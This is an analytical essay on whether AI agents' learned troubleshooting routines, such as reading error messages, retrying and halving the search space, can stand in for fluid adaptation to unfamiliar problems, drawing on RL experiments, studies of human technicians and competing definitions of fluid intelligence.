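# Generic troubleshooting routines as a learned substitute for fluid adaptation in AI agents

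## The argument and its four premises

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. It issues a command, clicks or calls a tool, sees the result, and then chooses its next step. Agents regularly run into obstacles, anything that makes the current plan fail or stall, such as a missing file, a login page or a program that crashes. They respond much like an experienced computer user, reading the error message, looking the problem up, trying again, and changing one thing to see what happens. These are troubleshooting routines, which work in many places because they do not depend on the subject matter.

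People who are stuck can also do something harder, which is to work out how an unfamiliar situation behaves from very little experience of it and act on the result. This is called fluid adaptation here, after psychologists' distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence, which *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* illustrates by contrasting proving a novel theorem with knowing one's multiplication tables. Many observers think that today's agents are much weaker at fluid adaptation than at using what they learned in training. The argument examined here is that this weakness matters less than one would expect, because learned routines get an agent past most unfamiliar obstacles anyway.

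### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent to start Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own servers, and the agent has never used it before. The agent runs the start command, and the program stops with an error. According to the error message, which a user posted in the forum thread *Bootstrap checks failed*, the setting vm.max_map_count is 65530, which "is too low", and must be raised to at least 262144. The agent searches for the setting's name and finds *Increase virtual memory*, a manual page from Elastic, the company behind the program. The page gives a one-line command that raises the limit and names the file to edit to keep the change after a restart. The agent runs the command, and the program then starts without the error.

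None of these steps needed a new concept. Elastic's *Maximum map count check* explains that Elasticsearch handles files on disk as if they were stretches of memory, which takes a great many "memory-mapped areas", so the program checks at start-up that Linux allows enough of them. The agent does not need to know this, because engineers at Elastic had already connected the limit to the failures and put the result into a check, a message and a manual page. They had already made the abstraction (a rule drawn from particular observations that also holds for new cases), so the agent only had to copy a name and a number.

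An agent using the routine can also recover from typing mistakes. The forum user mistyped the number as 26144 and as 261244, both of which are too small. An agent that did the same would see the error again, now showing its wrong figure, and could compare that figure with the required one. But the user also asked whether the change might harm other services on the machine. The error message does not cover this, and an agent that only followed the message would not have asked. Someone on the forum answered that raising the limit has no side effect in itself.

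The example is favorable to the argument in one respect, because Elasticsearch is so widely used that a language model has very likely seen this exact error in its training data and may recall the fix without looking anything up. The argument depends on the case of an obscure program with an equally good error message, where the steps would be the same.

In real transcripts, generic routines are harder to separate from stored knowledge of the subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave language models a bare virtual computer and set them problems from mathematics, chemistry and other fields. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. It installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. Instead of fixing the conflict, the model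 installed a Java runtime, looked up the latest release of another program, OPSIN, and installed that. By its eighteenth turn it had the molecular structures. Swapping a broken tool for a working one is a highly generic routine, but the model also had to know that OPSIN exists and turns chemical names into structures. Even in a clean success like this one, it is hard to say how far the routine would have got without that knowledge.

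People have long relied on such routines. In 2009 the web comic xkcd published one as a flowchart for parents, co-workers and other "not computer people", and joked that the family's "computer expert" often does not know the program either. The user clicks something and checks whether it worked. Once the options run out, they search the web for the program's name plus a few words about the task, and follow any instructions they find. After half an hour, they ask for help or give up.

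### Agents, environments and reinforcement learning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI older than language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which an agent acts, the environment responds with feedback, and the agent uses that feedback to choose its next action. The environment can be a piece of software, a website, a game or a simulator. The language model is the part of the agent that turns a text prompt into an answer, which serves as the action.

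In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the environment was the virtual computer. The model had three tools: a command line, a file editor, and a signal that it had finished. After each action, the software around the model, called the harness, added the action and its result to a running history, which the model received at the next turn. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In this experiment, a rollout ended when the model gave the finish signal or ran out of turns.

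The history grows during a rollout, but the model itself normally doesn't change. Lasting change happens earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces many rollouts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those. In the common form, which Cheng and colleagues also used, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Reading an error message is therefore not rewarded directly, but it becomes a habit if rollouts that include it succeed more often than rollouts that don't.

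### The premises

No single text seems to set out the whole argument. Its parts are scattered over papers, interviews and forum threads, and the nearest thing to a full statement is one sentence in a comment under the forum post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*. The commenter suggests that training on diverse agentic tasks leaves a model with "crystallised heuristics for runtime exploration and in-context updating". In plainer words, the model stores habits for exploring while a task is under way and for revising its guesses as results come in. The same commenter wishes for better evidence on the point. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

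1. Most unfamiliar obstacles come with information that a general procedure can use.
2. RL rewards such procedures and so strengthens them.
3. The procedures carry over to environments that were not part of the training.
4. Carrying them out takes little or no fresh abstraction.

Therefore an agent that is weak in fluid adaptation can still handle most unfamiliar obstacles.

The claim that most obstacles come with usable information is about the world, so its truth doesn't depend on what happens inside the models. It is plausible for software because people write software for other people and supply error messages, manuals and forums along with it. The developer andrewlngdn (2026) reports in *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* that the best agents do well in unfamiliar environments if they have "the right tools and docs", and that small models often struggle with problems they did not see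 in training. Whether most obstacles come with usable information also depends on which obstacles are counted. Most failures on a Linux server produce some diagnostic feedback (information that shows what went wrong or narrows down the cause), while a puzzle game without instructions may produce almost none.

The easiest part to believe is that RL strengthens these procedures, and Cheng and colleagues provide a small illustration. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, which scored lower on mathematics problems with a computer (32.5%) than without one (46.0%). It worked aimlessly, averaging 23.7 turns per task, and each of the three activities the researchers tracked (fetching outside resources, handling files, and running computations) occurred in fewer than 3% of those turns. They then used RL to train it on reading tasks whose source documents were stored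 as files on the virtual computer, sometimes among irrelevant ones, so the model had to search for them. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns, the three rates had risen to between 4% and 7%, and its mathematics score with the computer had risen to 53.3%.

The rates can mislead because they are shares of turns, and the model took far fewer turns after training. Multiplying each rate by the number of turns gives roughly 0.7 file operations per task before training and 0.5 after. So the training seems mostly to have removed aimless turns, and there is little sign that the model used its tools more often in absolute terms. This still fits the premise, since much of troubleshooting is dropping what does not work. A larger model that already used the computer well barely changed its habits.

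The same experiment also tests whether the procedures carry over to other tasks. The small model improved at mathematics and chemistry, although its training material had nothing to do with either. A comparison model that had the same RL on the same material, but without the computer, hardly improved when it later got to use one (33.1% in mathematics). This suggests that practice on the computer taught the small model a transferable habit. On a standard test of repairing real software, however, both versions went from 11.2% to 12.8%, so that practice brought no extra benefit on the tasks where one would most expect obstacles. The virtual computer was also the same in training and testing, so the experiment tested transfer only to new tasks, which is easier than transfer to a new environment.

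An older result has the same strength and limit. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes game-playing agents, not language models, that DeepMind trained by RL on a huge and constantly changing range of games in simulated 3D worlds. The agents scored at least some reward in every test game that a human could solve, and they could play versions of capture the flag and hide and seek that were unlike anything in their training. When an agent did not know how to reach its goal, it would often move things about until it recognised that the goal had been met. The agents had learned trial and error from reward as a general habit, and they applied it to unfamiliar games. But the controls and physics never changed from game to game, and each agent could see a description of its goal, so it could tell when to stop.

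AI companies are betting on this kind of carry-over. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why companies build training environments for particular applications if their models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is not to teach every possible skill. Early language models generalised poorly until developers trained them on text of every sort, and he expects varied training to help RL generalise in the same way. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company that builds such environments, made a similar forecast in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). These are the hopes of people with something to sell, and they are much weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

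The claim that the routines need little fresh abstraction seems right for reading a message and following a manual. The xkcd routine fits on one page and its user does not have to understand anything. The claim seems much less obvious for testing guesses, because the model first needs a guess. If the likely causes resemble problems it has met before, it can draw candidates from stored knowledge and only has to work through them with the routine. But coming up with a cause unlike anything it has met requires the abstraction that the routine was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing among routines raises a similar worry, since *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that on long tasks a model may have the right heuristics and still not know which to apply, or in what order.

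### The strong and the weak version

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, routines replace fluid adaptation, so an agent can search, retry and test its way past any obstacle that a person could overcome by working out how a strange situation behaves, though perhaps less efficiently. In the weak version, some obstacles do require fluid adaptation, but they are rare in the work people want agents to do.

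A single type of obstacle that defeats every routine would refute the strong version. The weak version is a claim about frequency, so no single failure refutes it, and it can be true of office software but false of scientific research. In Patel's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, takes a position close to the weak version, though about the related ability to learn on the job over months. Amodei thinks AI can get most of the way without that ability, but also says that models are already very good at adapting within a single session. Amodei is therefore not conceding that agents adapt poorly and get by on routines.

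Even if the weak version is true, an agent that handles most obstacles may still fail many tasks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, cites an observation by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that an AI with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a task that needs 15 correct steps. Similarly, if routines get an agent past 95% of obstacles, and a task contains 15 independent obstacles that it must pass, its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. At 99%, it is 86%. For long tasks, "rarely necessary" therefore has to mean very rarely, unless the agent can go around an obstacle that it cannot solve, as the chemistry agent did.

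The dispute matters because some people expect weakness at novel problems to keep AI agents from acting on their own for long. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* judged that the agents of the time got stuck because they "cannot experiment and learn from their errors", and that they would mostly assist human workers for the near future. If the argument from routines is right, agents could work unsupervised for long stretches while remaining poor at fluid adaptation. Anyone counting on that weakness for extra time to make AI safe would then have less time than they think.

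## The common troubleshooting routines and what each one needs

A stuck agent mostly uses seven routines: reading the error message, consulting the documentation, searching for other people's accounts of the problem, retrying, changing one thing at a time, halving the search space, and testing a hypothesis. Each routine needs a particular kind of information and is useless without it, however well the agent carries it out.

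### Reading, looking up and searching

Reading the error message takes the least work of these routines, usually a single step. The agent prints the whole output, finds the earliest error (later ones are often consequences of it), picks out any name, number or line the message contains, and acts on that. The Elasticsearch message was ideal for this because it gave an exact name and numbers. A message like "Something went wrong" gives the agent nothing to act on.

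Documentation helps when the message names a thing without giving the remedy. The agent identifies the program and version, finds the right passage, checks that it describes the agent's own case, and follows it. Most of the work is reading, and a long manual also fills up the history that the model receives at every turn. The routine is useless for an undocumented program, and it can do harm if the page describes an older version that behaved differently. It also requires a term to look up, since a user who has never heard of memory-mapped areas won't turn to that entry in a manual unless they learn the name elsewhere.

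Looking things up can partly make up for not understanding a system. *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid* describes two experiments in which engineers from the control centres of Dutch navy frigates had to solve unfamiliar faults. In the first, the number of faults an engineer solved correlated at 0.85 with the engineer's knowledge of the system. In the second, the share of correct solutions rose from 62% to 89% when engineers had a simple help facility to compensate for missing knowledge.

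This is encouraging for the argument from routines, because the extra facts came from outside and the engineers only had to use them. The gain was also the same for electrical and mechanical engineers. But all of them were professionals who already knew ships, and the people who built the help facility presumably had a good idea of which facts would be useful, whereas a general manual is less targeted.

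Searching lets an agent use other people's experience of the same problem. The agent removes details specific to its machine, such as file paths and user names, from the error message and searches for the rest. It then compares the results with its own symptoms and software version and tries the most promising fix. Searching takes little effort, but the fixes may be wrong, and trying a bad one can leave the machine in a worse state. The routine needs a distinctive phrase to search for and a published account of the same problem, so it works best with popular software and is useless for a company's internal system that no outsider has seen.

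### Retrying

To retry is to repeat the failed action unchanged, perhaps after a pause. The agent needs hardly any information for this, only a way to tell whether the action worked. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, after five tries and 97% after ten. This is why retrying works well against an overloaded server or a dropped connection.

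The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but a misspelt file name will fail every time. Often an agent does not know which sort of fault it has. Suppose that half of all failures are permanent, and that in the other half each new try succeeds with probability 0.3. At least one of five tries then succeeds only 42% of the time, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. After five failures in a row, the chance that the fault is permanent has risen from 50% to 86%, so further retries are mostly wasted.

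The main downside of a retry is usually the time it takes, but some actions are dangerous to repeat. A payment that seemed to fail may have gone through, in which case a retry charges the customer twice. A language model may also fail in the same way again, because its earlier attempt is still in the history and it may produce something very similar.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test one change at a time, the agent records the current state, changes a setting, reruns the program, compares the results, and restores the setting if nothing improved. An agent that changes five settings at once may get the program running, but the result won't show which change fixed it or whether the other four broke anything else.

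Changing one thing at a time requires a list of things to change, a way to undo each change, and a result that looks different when a change matters. If one of ten on-off settings is wrong, the routine takes at most ten runs, while there are 1,024 combinations of all ten. The routine fails if two settings are wrong and either one alone is enough to stop the program. Correcting only one leads to the same failure, so the agent will probably conclude that the setting was fine and put it back. Trying every pair takes up to 45 more runs. If the program instead gives a different error after the first correction, the agent can keep that correction and go on to the next.

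### Halving the search space

Halving works when the possible causes of a fault are in a sequence. Suppose a program stopped working at some point during its last 1,000 changes. The agent tests the version after change 500. If that version works, the culprit is among the later changes; otherwise, it is among the first 500. Each test removes half of the remaining changes. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten tests are enough, whereas checking the changes one by one would take around 500 tests on average. The agent does not need to understand any of the changes. The same method works on hardware, and *An Exploratory Qualitative Investigation into How Introductory Students Troubleshoot* (2024), a study of students with a faulty circuit, describes it as checking the circuit at a midpoint.

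Each test has to give a clear yes or no. If a test is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and a single wrong answer sends the search into the half that doesn't contain the culprit. Intermittent faults are especially bad. If the bug shows up in only 30% of runs, a crash proves that a version is faulty, but one successful run is weak evidence that it isn't. By the same formula used for retries, the agent needs 13 successful runs to bring the chance of missing a faulty version below 1%, so ten tests can require as many as 130 runs.

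Halving also can't find a cause that isn't among the changes being searched. If the program stopped working because the disk is full, every version will fail, and the search will wrongly identify the first change as the cause. The agent can catch this by retesting the old version that used to work, but it has to think of doing so.

### Testing a hypothesis

An agent that tests a hypothesis proposes a cause and works out what it would observe if, and only if, that were the cause. It then makes the easiest observation that can distinguish the two cases, and keeps or drops the cause depending on the result. *Learning to Troubleshoot* (Jonassen and Hung, 2006), a review of research on how people find faults, cites a similar breakdown into four subtasks: describing the problem, generating possible causes, testing them, and evaluating the outcome.

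Testing hypotheses differs from the other routines because the troubleshooter has to supply the possible causes, and there is no general recipe for generating them. In the other routines, the candidates come from a definite source. An error message contains the name of a setting, a manual page contains a command, and the version history lists all 1,000 changes.

This limits what good testing can achieve. If the agent's list of possible causes includes the true one in 60% of cases, even flawless testing solves at most 60%. In the other 40%, the routine is useless and wastes effort, because the agent runs every test on the list before it finds out that the list was wrong.

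People mostly guess the cause of a fault from memory. Jonassen and Hung describe an airline maintenance worker with 25 years of experience on the DC-9 who correctly diagnosed an electrical problem on one from a single symptom. When no similar case comes to mind, a troubleshooter has to compare what the system is doing with what it should be doing, and reason from a mental model of its parts. Jonassen and Hung argue that people who lack such a model cannot come up with adequate hypotheses. According to one of the studies they cite, novices guess more or less at random, and sometimes suspect parts of the system that could not contain the fault.

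Even experts find it hard to form beliefs about the cause of a failure. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) lists this among the main difficulties of expert maintenance staff in computer-controlled factories, along with collecting background information and testing hypotheses. Guessing too early is also risky. Jonassen and Hung cite research in which experts and novices alike tended not to question their initial picture of the problem.

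### Weak methods

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs meant to solve problems as people do, called general procedures of this sort *weak methods*. A weak method needs little information about the task, which lets it apply almost anywhere but also usually makes it slow. One example is generating candidate solutions and testing each of them. Another is means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal, picks an action that reduces the difference, and repeats. A domain-specific method, such as the quadratic formula, gets to the answer directly but works only for one kind of problem.

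The speed of a weak method depends heavily on feedback. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. The burglar needs no extra skill or knowledge of locks, because the whole improvement comes from the clicks. Diagnostic feedback helps an agent that changes one thing at a time in the same way.

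Knowledge can speed up the search as well. Jonassen and Hung list five general strategies that troubleshooters use:

- trial and error, which means attacking any part of the system that might be at fault and is most common among novices
- exhaustive testing of every possible fault, which is practical only in simple systems
- tracing a path through the system, either forwards from a point that works or backwards from the symptom
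- halving
- looking for mismatches between what the system does and what it should do

Trial and error needs almost no knowledge. Tracing needs a map of the system, and searching for mismatches needs a thorough grasp of how the parts normally behave and interact. So even among "general" strategies, the less wasteful ones tend to require more knowledge of the particular system. Halving is the closest to an exception, and Jonassen and Hung recommend it for complex systems when there is no strong evidence of where the fault is.

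Experienced people usually know something that points to one place. Suppose a mechanic knows that one part out of 1,000 is to blame in 80% of cases. Checking that part first, and halving only if it is sound, takes about three tests on average, compared with ten for halving from the start. This may be why Konradt, in a 1995 study that Jonassen and Hung cite, found that remembering past cases was the most frequent strategy in real-life troubleshooting, while halving and other general strategies played only a minor role. Jonassen and Hung add that little research has compared how effective general and specific strategies are, so experts' preferences don't prove that the general ones work badly.

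### What technicians do

In 1974, Jens Rasmussen and Aage Jensen published the classic study of how professional electronics technicians troubleshoot. They had technicians at a Danish research centre think aloud while repairing real instruments, and analysed the recordings. The technicians showed little interest in why an instrument had failed or how its circuits worked, and concentrated on finding where the fault was. They took many quick measurements, judged each one good or bad, and moved on to the next. A careful thinker could have learned more from each reading, but readings took very little time and this method spared the technicians a great deal of thought. Jonassen and Hung say Rasmussen's later work describes much the same approach, with many observations, simple decisions, and search procedures that do not depend on the system or the fault.

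Of all the research on people, this is probably the most favorable to the claim that troubleshooting takes little fresh abstraction. The technicians did their job well without explaining the failure. But they had two kinds of help. They knew what a normal reading was, from a diagram or from experience, so they could judge whether a reading was good or bad. And because the instrument had once worked, it had a known correct state, and replacing the faulty part was enough to restore it. An agent that has to get an unfamiliar system to do something for the first time may have no such reference point.

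### What training can add

Training research suggests that neither general procedures nor theoretical knowledge is enough on its own to make novices good troubleshooters. Nancy Morris and William Rouse reviewed this research in 1985. According to Jonassen and Hung's account of the review, instruction in theoretical principles was not an effective way to train troubleshooters, and students who received only that instruction were slower, made more errors and solved fewer problems. Demonstrating a sequence of steps did improve performance, but only on the demonstrated task.

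In a 1988 experiment by Swezey and colleagues, also in Jonassen and Hung's review, students who learned step-by-step procedures worked more accurately and made more of the correct checks than students who learned how the system was built. But the second group transferred its learning better. Students who have learned only the steps don't know what to do when the steps fail to reveal the fault.

Some training is even harmful. Rouse and colleagues trained people with a set of rules they had written for choosing diagnostic tests, and found negative transfer. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, define this as learning in one context that undermines a related performance in another. The practitioner's column *A Technicians Perspective* warns that teaching troubleshooting as a set of procedures inhibits learners from ever acquiring an expert's knowledge and reasoning.

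Not all of this evidence counts against the seven routines. "Press this, then measure that" is a script for a particular machine, so it predictably fails on another. Halving is also a procedure, but it includes no details about any machine. Experiments in which people learned a general strategy are more relevant, and a Dutch research group ran several with naval technicians.

*Een methode voor cognitieve taakanalyse* (Schaafstal and Schraagen, 1992) presents a method for analysing mental work that puts the structure of the task in one layer and knowledge of the domain in another. With van Berlo, Schaafstal and Schraagen then studied how novice technicians learn, starting with two observational studies of troubleshooting in its natural setting. According to Jonassen and Hung's summary, the group found that instructors who taught the theory could not troubleshoot or transfer their skills from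 one radar system to another, and that their trainees knew many details of the equipment but looked for faults unsystematically.

The group's remedy, structured troubleshooting, combines a strategy that is the same for every system with a description of the particular system. The description is broken down by function at several levels, so that a trainee can first find the faulty subsystem and then look inside it. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, compared technicians trained this way with technicians who had received the traditional training. Those trained in structured troubleshooting solved twice as many malfunctions, and in less time. According to the conference paper *Structured Troubleshooting*, the method also made it possible to cut the traditional course by 33% without loss in troubleshooting performance.

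Doubling the number of solved faults is a very large effect for a change in teaching. Other programs have had much less consistent results. In one study that Jonassen and Hung cite, 20 hours with SHERLOCK, a computer tutor for aircraft electronics, brought trainees to the level of experienced technicians. In another, trainees who had used it for 20 to 30 hours did no better than those who had trained on the job.

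The Dutch result also can't show that the general strategy was responsible, because the trainees received the strategy and the breakdown of the system together. *Training of systematic diagnosis*, which reports two further studies of naval technicians, helps separate the effects of the two. In the first study, novices had trouble recalling relevant knowledge when they had to generate or test causes, and keeping track of where they were and what to do next. The researchers built and tested a guidance system and found that support with strategy was not effective, even though a general procedure seems well suited to the second problem. They thought this might be because the novices lacked basic troubleshooting skills.

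Together, the studies suggest that a general procedure helps people who have relevant knowledge of the system, or who receive it with the procedure, and does little for people who have neither that knowledge nor the basic skills. The engineers with the help facility fit this pattern, since they were already professionals and solved most of the unfamiliar faults once the missing facts were available. The evidence is thin and comes largely from a single navy.

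### General skills and subject knowledge

Psychologists have had a broader version of this argument, over whether good thinking depends on general strategies or on deep knowledge of a subject. In *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989), Perkins and Salomon reviewed some thirty years of the debate and concluded that both sides had oversimplified. In their view, general and specialised knowledge work together. They compare general skills to hands, which need something to grip. Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, similarly says that general skills can make thinking more flexible but cannot stand alone, and that students should learn them in close connection with several subjects.

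Salomon and Perkins's *Rocky Roads to Transfer* also distinguishes two ways in which a skill can reach a new context. *Low-road transfer* comes from long and varied practice, after which a new situation triggers the well-learned behaviour automatically. *High-road transfer* requires a person to deliberately draw out a principle in one context and apply it in another. The argument from routines depends on low-road transfer being enough. An agent that has practised on thousands of broken programs will read the log of the next one without working out that logs are worth reading. But the new situation has to resemble the old ones in some way that the agent picks up on, and a very strange situation might trigger no routine or the wrong one.

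A language model has one advantage over a naval trainee, which is that it has read more manuals, forum threads and textbooks than any technician could. It therefore often has knowledge that the routines can use, even in a program it has never used. If knowledge of the system is what limits people, agents should get further than most people with the same routines. Where the model's knowledge runs out, documentation can take its place, as the help facility did on the frigates. The hard case is an undocumented system unlike anything in the training data, because the agent then needs fluid adaptation, which means building up its knowledge of the system from its own observations.

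## Telling a learned routine from fluid adaptation

The argument from routines assumes that following a stored procedure differs from working out something new. Psychologists and AI researchers have drawn that line in different places, and at least one definition makes the argument false regardless of what experiments show.

### Three definitions

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallised" in the 1940s. Fluid ability, for Cattell, is a general capacity to see how things relate, familiar or not. Crystallised ability consists of habits formed long ago in a particular field. Fluid ability produced those habits, but they no longer require insight. Someone learning to reverse a trailer has to work out that it swings the opposite way to the steering wheel, but years later reverses one without thinking.

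This description of crystallised ability fits troubleshooting routines well. The main difference is that a model learns its routines from human writing and from RL, and may never have had the insight behind them. Cattell was also describing people, based on patterns in their test scores, and a language model's abilities may not divide in the same way.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to judging a system by its skill, because developers can buy skill with training data or build it in. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. For a single task, and leaving out some weights and averages, the measure is

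(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Each quantity except skill is a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share the system had before it started, and experience is the share it gained through practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share that even the shortest solution to the practice problems does not provide. No general method can compute the shortest program, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

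An invented example shows how the formula treats a stored routine. Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and two systems both reach full skill, which counts as 1. A newcomer with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3 scores 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. An agent that arrives with a suitable routine has priors of 0.7, needs experience of only 0.1, and scores 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Someone who only wanted the task done would choose the agent, because it reaches the same skill with a third as much experience. It gets half the score because the formula counts the stored routine as priors, which increase the denominator.

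Chollet designed his test, ARC, to rely as little as possible on what any solver already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to*, a commentary on an interview, Chollet considers the puzzles simple and says they need very little knowledge. In remarks from January 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Chollet said that a system that passes the first version of ARC has "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that passing shows little about how close it is to a human. Models have passed that version, so even by Chollet's standard they have some fluid intelligence.

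Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* defines crystallised intelligence in AI systems as the performance a system reaches with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement it gets from using its full capacity for thought, which includes computing power and the algorithms that direct it. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a network that proposes plausible moves at a glance provides the crystallised part, and a search through possible continuations the fluid part. But programmers wrote that search as a fixed procedure that runs the same way for every position.

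The definitions disagree about an agent that uses repeated halving to find which of 1,000 changes broke a program. A blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time, while ten reliable tests make the answer certain. Under Cotton-Barratt's definition, almost all of that performance is fluid, at least if running tests counts as thinking. Under Cattell's, it is crystallised, because halving is an old habit and the agent has not seen any new relation. The agent would also do badly on Chollet's measure, because it already knew the procedure and learned only one fact about one program, which is hardly a new skill.

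An agent that gets past most obstacles by using routines well has strong fluid intelligence under Cotton-Barratt's definition. The argument that such an agent has weak fluid intelligence only makes sense under a definition closer to Cattell's or Chollet's.

Fluid adaptation means working out how an unfamiliar situation behaves, which is close to Cattell's account, and doing so from little experience, which is close to Chollet's. What the agent finds must also be an abstraction. "The program crashes whenever two people save at once" is an abstraction because it predicts what will happen tomorrow with two different people, while "Change 612 broke the program" is only a fact. Crystallised ability covers whatever the model had stored before the rollout began, including procedures as well as facts.

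### What current models have

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that current models are not very smart, and that they compensate with very broad knowledge and strong heuristics, most of them specific to one domain. Among people, knowledge and quickness tend to go together because everyone's learning time and memory are limited. A person who has mastered a lot of law is probably also good with unfamiliar problems. Models can train for much longer and seem able to memorise much more, so it is a mistake to infer the same from their exam results.

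This supports only half of the argument from routines. Greenblatt agrees that models are weak in fluid intelligence and rely on something else, but he thinks they rely mostly on domain-specific heuristics, and the argument requires general procedures. An agent could know a hundred tricks for Linux servers and still not know what to do in a program for designing bridges.

Greenblatt also distinguishes short-run adaptation from efficient learning over a longer period, and thinks models are relatively better at adapting in the short run. This helps the argument a little, since most obstacles come up and have to be solved within a single rollout. Weakness at longer-term learning would matter more for an agent that had to master a company's peculiar in-house system over three weeks.

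Someone who replied to Greenblatt drew the line by topic instead. On this view, pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text) gives a weak but general ability to learn from whatever is in the prompt. RL then adds crystallised ability that, in use, amounts to strong fluid ability. This ability is real within the topics that RL covered, but outside them the model falls back on its weaker ability from pretraining. Unlike these models, people can often adapt well in a subject they know little about.

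If this account is right, it makes little sense to ask how fluid an agent is without naming a topic, and performance should drop sharply just outside the topics RL covered. But those topics are hard to identify because AI companies publish little about their training tasks. After any failure, it is easy to say that the task must have been outside the covered topics, but the account explains failures only if someone can use it to predict them.

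Some failures happen because the agent did not know something the task setter knew. A tester can check this by giving the agent the missing facts and running it again. If it now succeeds, the failure was at least partly due to a lack of information. The help facility for the Dutch frigate engineers worked this way. Success on the second run does not rule out poor adaptation, because a better adapter might have discovered the missing facts without help.

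The comment under *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* about "crystallised heuristics" for exploring and updating leads to a third position, that RL may also store ways of learning. An agent could then apply its habits of exploration to topics its training never covered, and its performance would decline gradually outside those it did cover, rather than drop sharply.

Some indirect evidence supports this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained by RL on checkable tasks develop strategies for "going back and forth to figure things out". Abdulsalam (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, similarly concluded that the model has weak procedural ingredients before RL, which RL builds into reliable higher-level strategies. But strategies for reasoning through a puzzle may not work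 for exploring unfamiliar software, and the commenter offered the idea only provisionally.

The positions imply different behaviour from an agent in an undocumented program unlike anything in its training. If its heuristics are mostly domain-specific, it should apply tricks from the wrong domain. If RL gives fluid ability only within the topics it covered, the agent should suddenly look like a much weaker model, even in how it explores. If habits of exploration have crystallised, it should explore sensibly, taking notes and undoing changes that did not help, but might still fail to understand what it finds.

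### Is "substitute" the wrong word?

A routine for getting past any obstacle would have to cover obstacles whose causes nobody has ever described, so at some point it would need an instruction like "work out how this thing behaves, and act on that". That is the definition of fluid adaptation, so the routine would be fluid adaptation rather than a replacement for it. A more limited routine could not replace all of fluid adaptation. It therefore seems wrong to call either routine a substitute.

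The sliding scale in *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* makes this objection stronger. The scale runs from shallow heuristics that work only locally to a deep model of the world and reasoning that can deal with any environment. According to the post, signs of fluidity include how many tasks a pattern is relevant to and how much useful behaviour the system packs into a small space. Halving takes a sentence to explain and works on software, circuits and blocked pipes, so by these criteria it is more fluid than almost anything else an agent knows. Human fluid adaptation could also be a collection of routines, produced by evolution instead of RL.

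The objection holds for an unlimited routine, which weakens the strong version of the argument. If routines could do everything fluid adaptation does, it would be better to say that RL had taught the agent fluid adaptation than that the agent lacked it.

The objection is much weaker against the routines that agents actually use. A routine can fairly be called a substitute for fluid adaptation when the agent takes a possible cause from memory or a manual, but not when it has to work one out from its own observations, because that is itself fluid adaptation. The weak version of the argument requires only that memory and manuals be enough most of the time.

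Routines and fluid adaptation also need different things from the environment. Imagine a storeroom lock with 100 possible codes, from 0 to 99. Each morning the code goes up by 7, starting again from 0 after 99, and the lock only shows whether an attempt was right. Trying the codes one after another takes about 50 attempts a day, no matter how many days pass. Someone who spots the pattern after three days needs only one attempt a day from then on. Over ten days, the routine takes roughly 505 attempts, while the person who spots the pattern takes roughly 159.

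They do equally well on the first day, so one obstacle would not tell them apart. The difference appears only over a series of related obstacles, because an abstraction reduces the work needed for the later ones. The routine also works only where wrong attempts are allowed. If the lock started to jam after three mistakes a day, only the person with the rule could still get in. If the codes were random, however, there would be no rule to find, and fluid adaptation would be no better than trying everything.

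An abstraction helps an agent on later tasks only if the agent remembers it. A model normally starts each rollout with no memory of earlier ones, unless its harness saves notes. A comment on the crystallised-intelligence post argues that this makes fluid intelligence far more important, since a system that never remembers its solution has to solve the same problem as if it were new every time.

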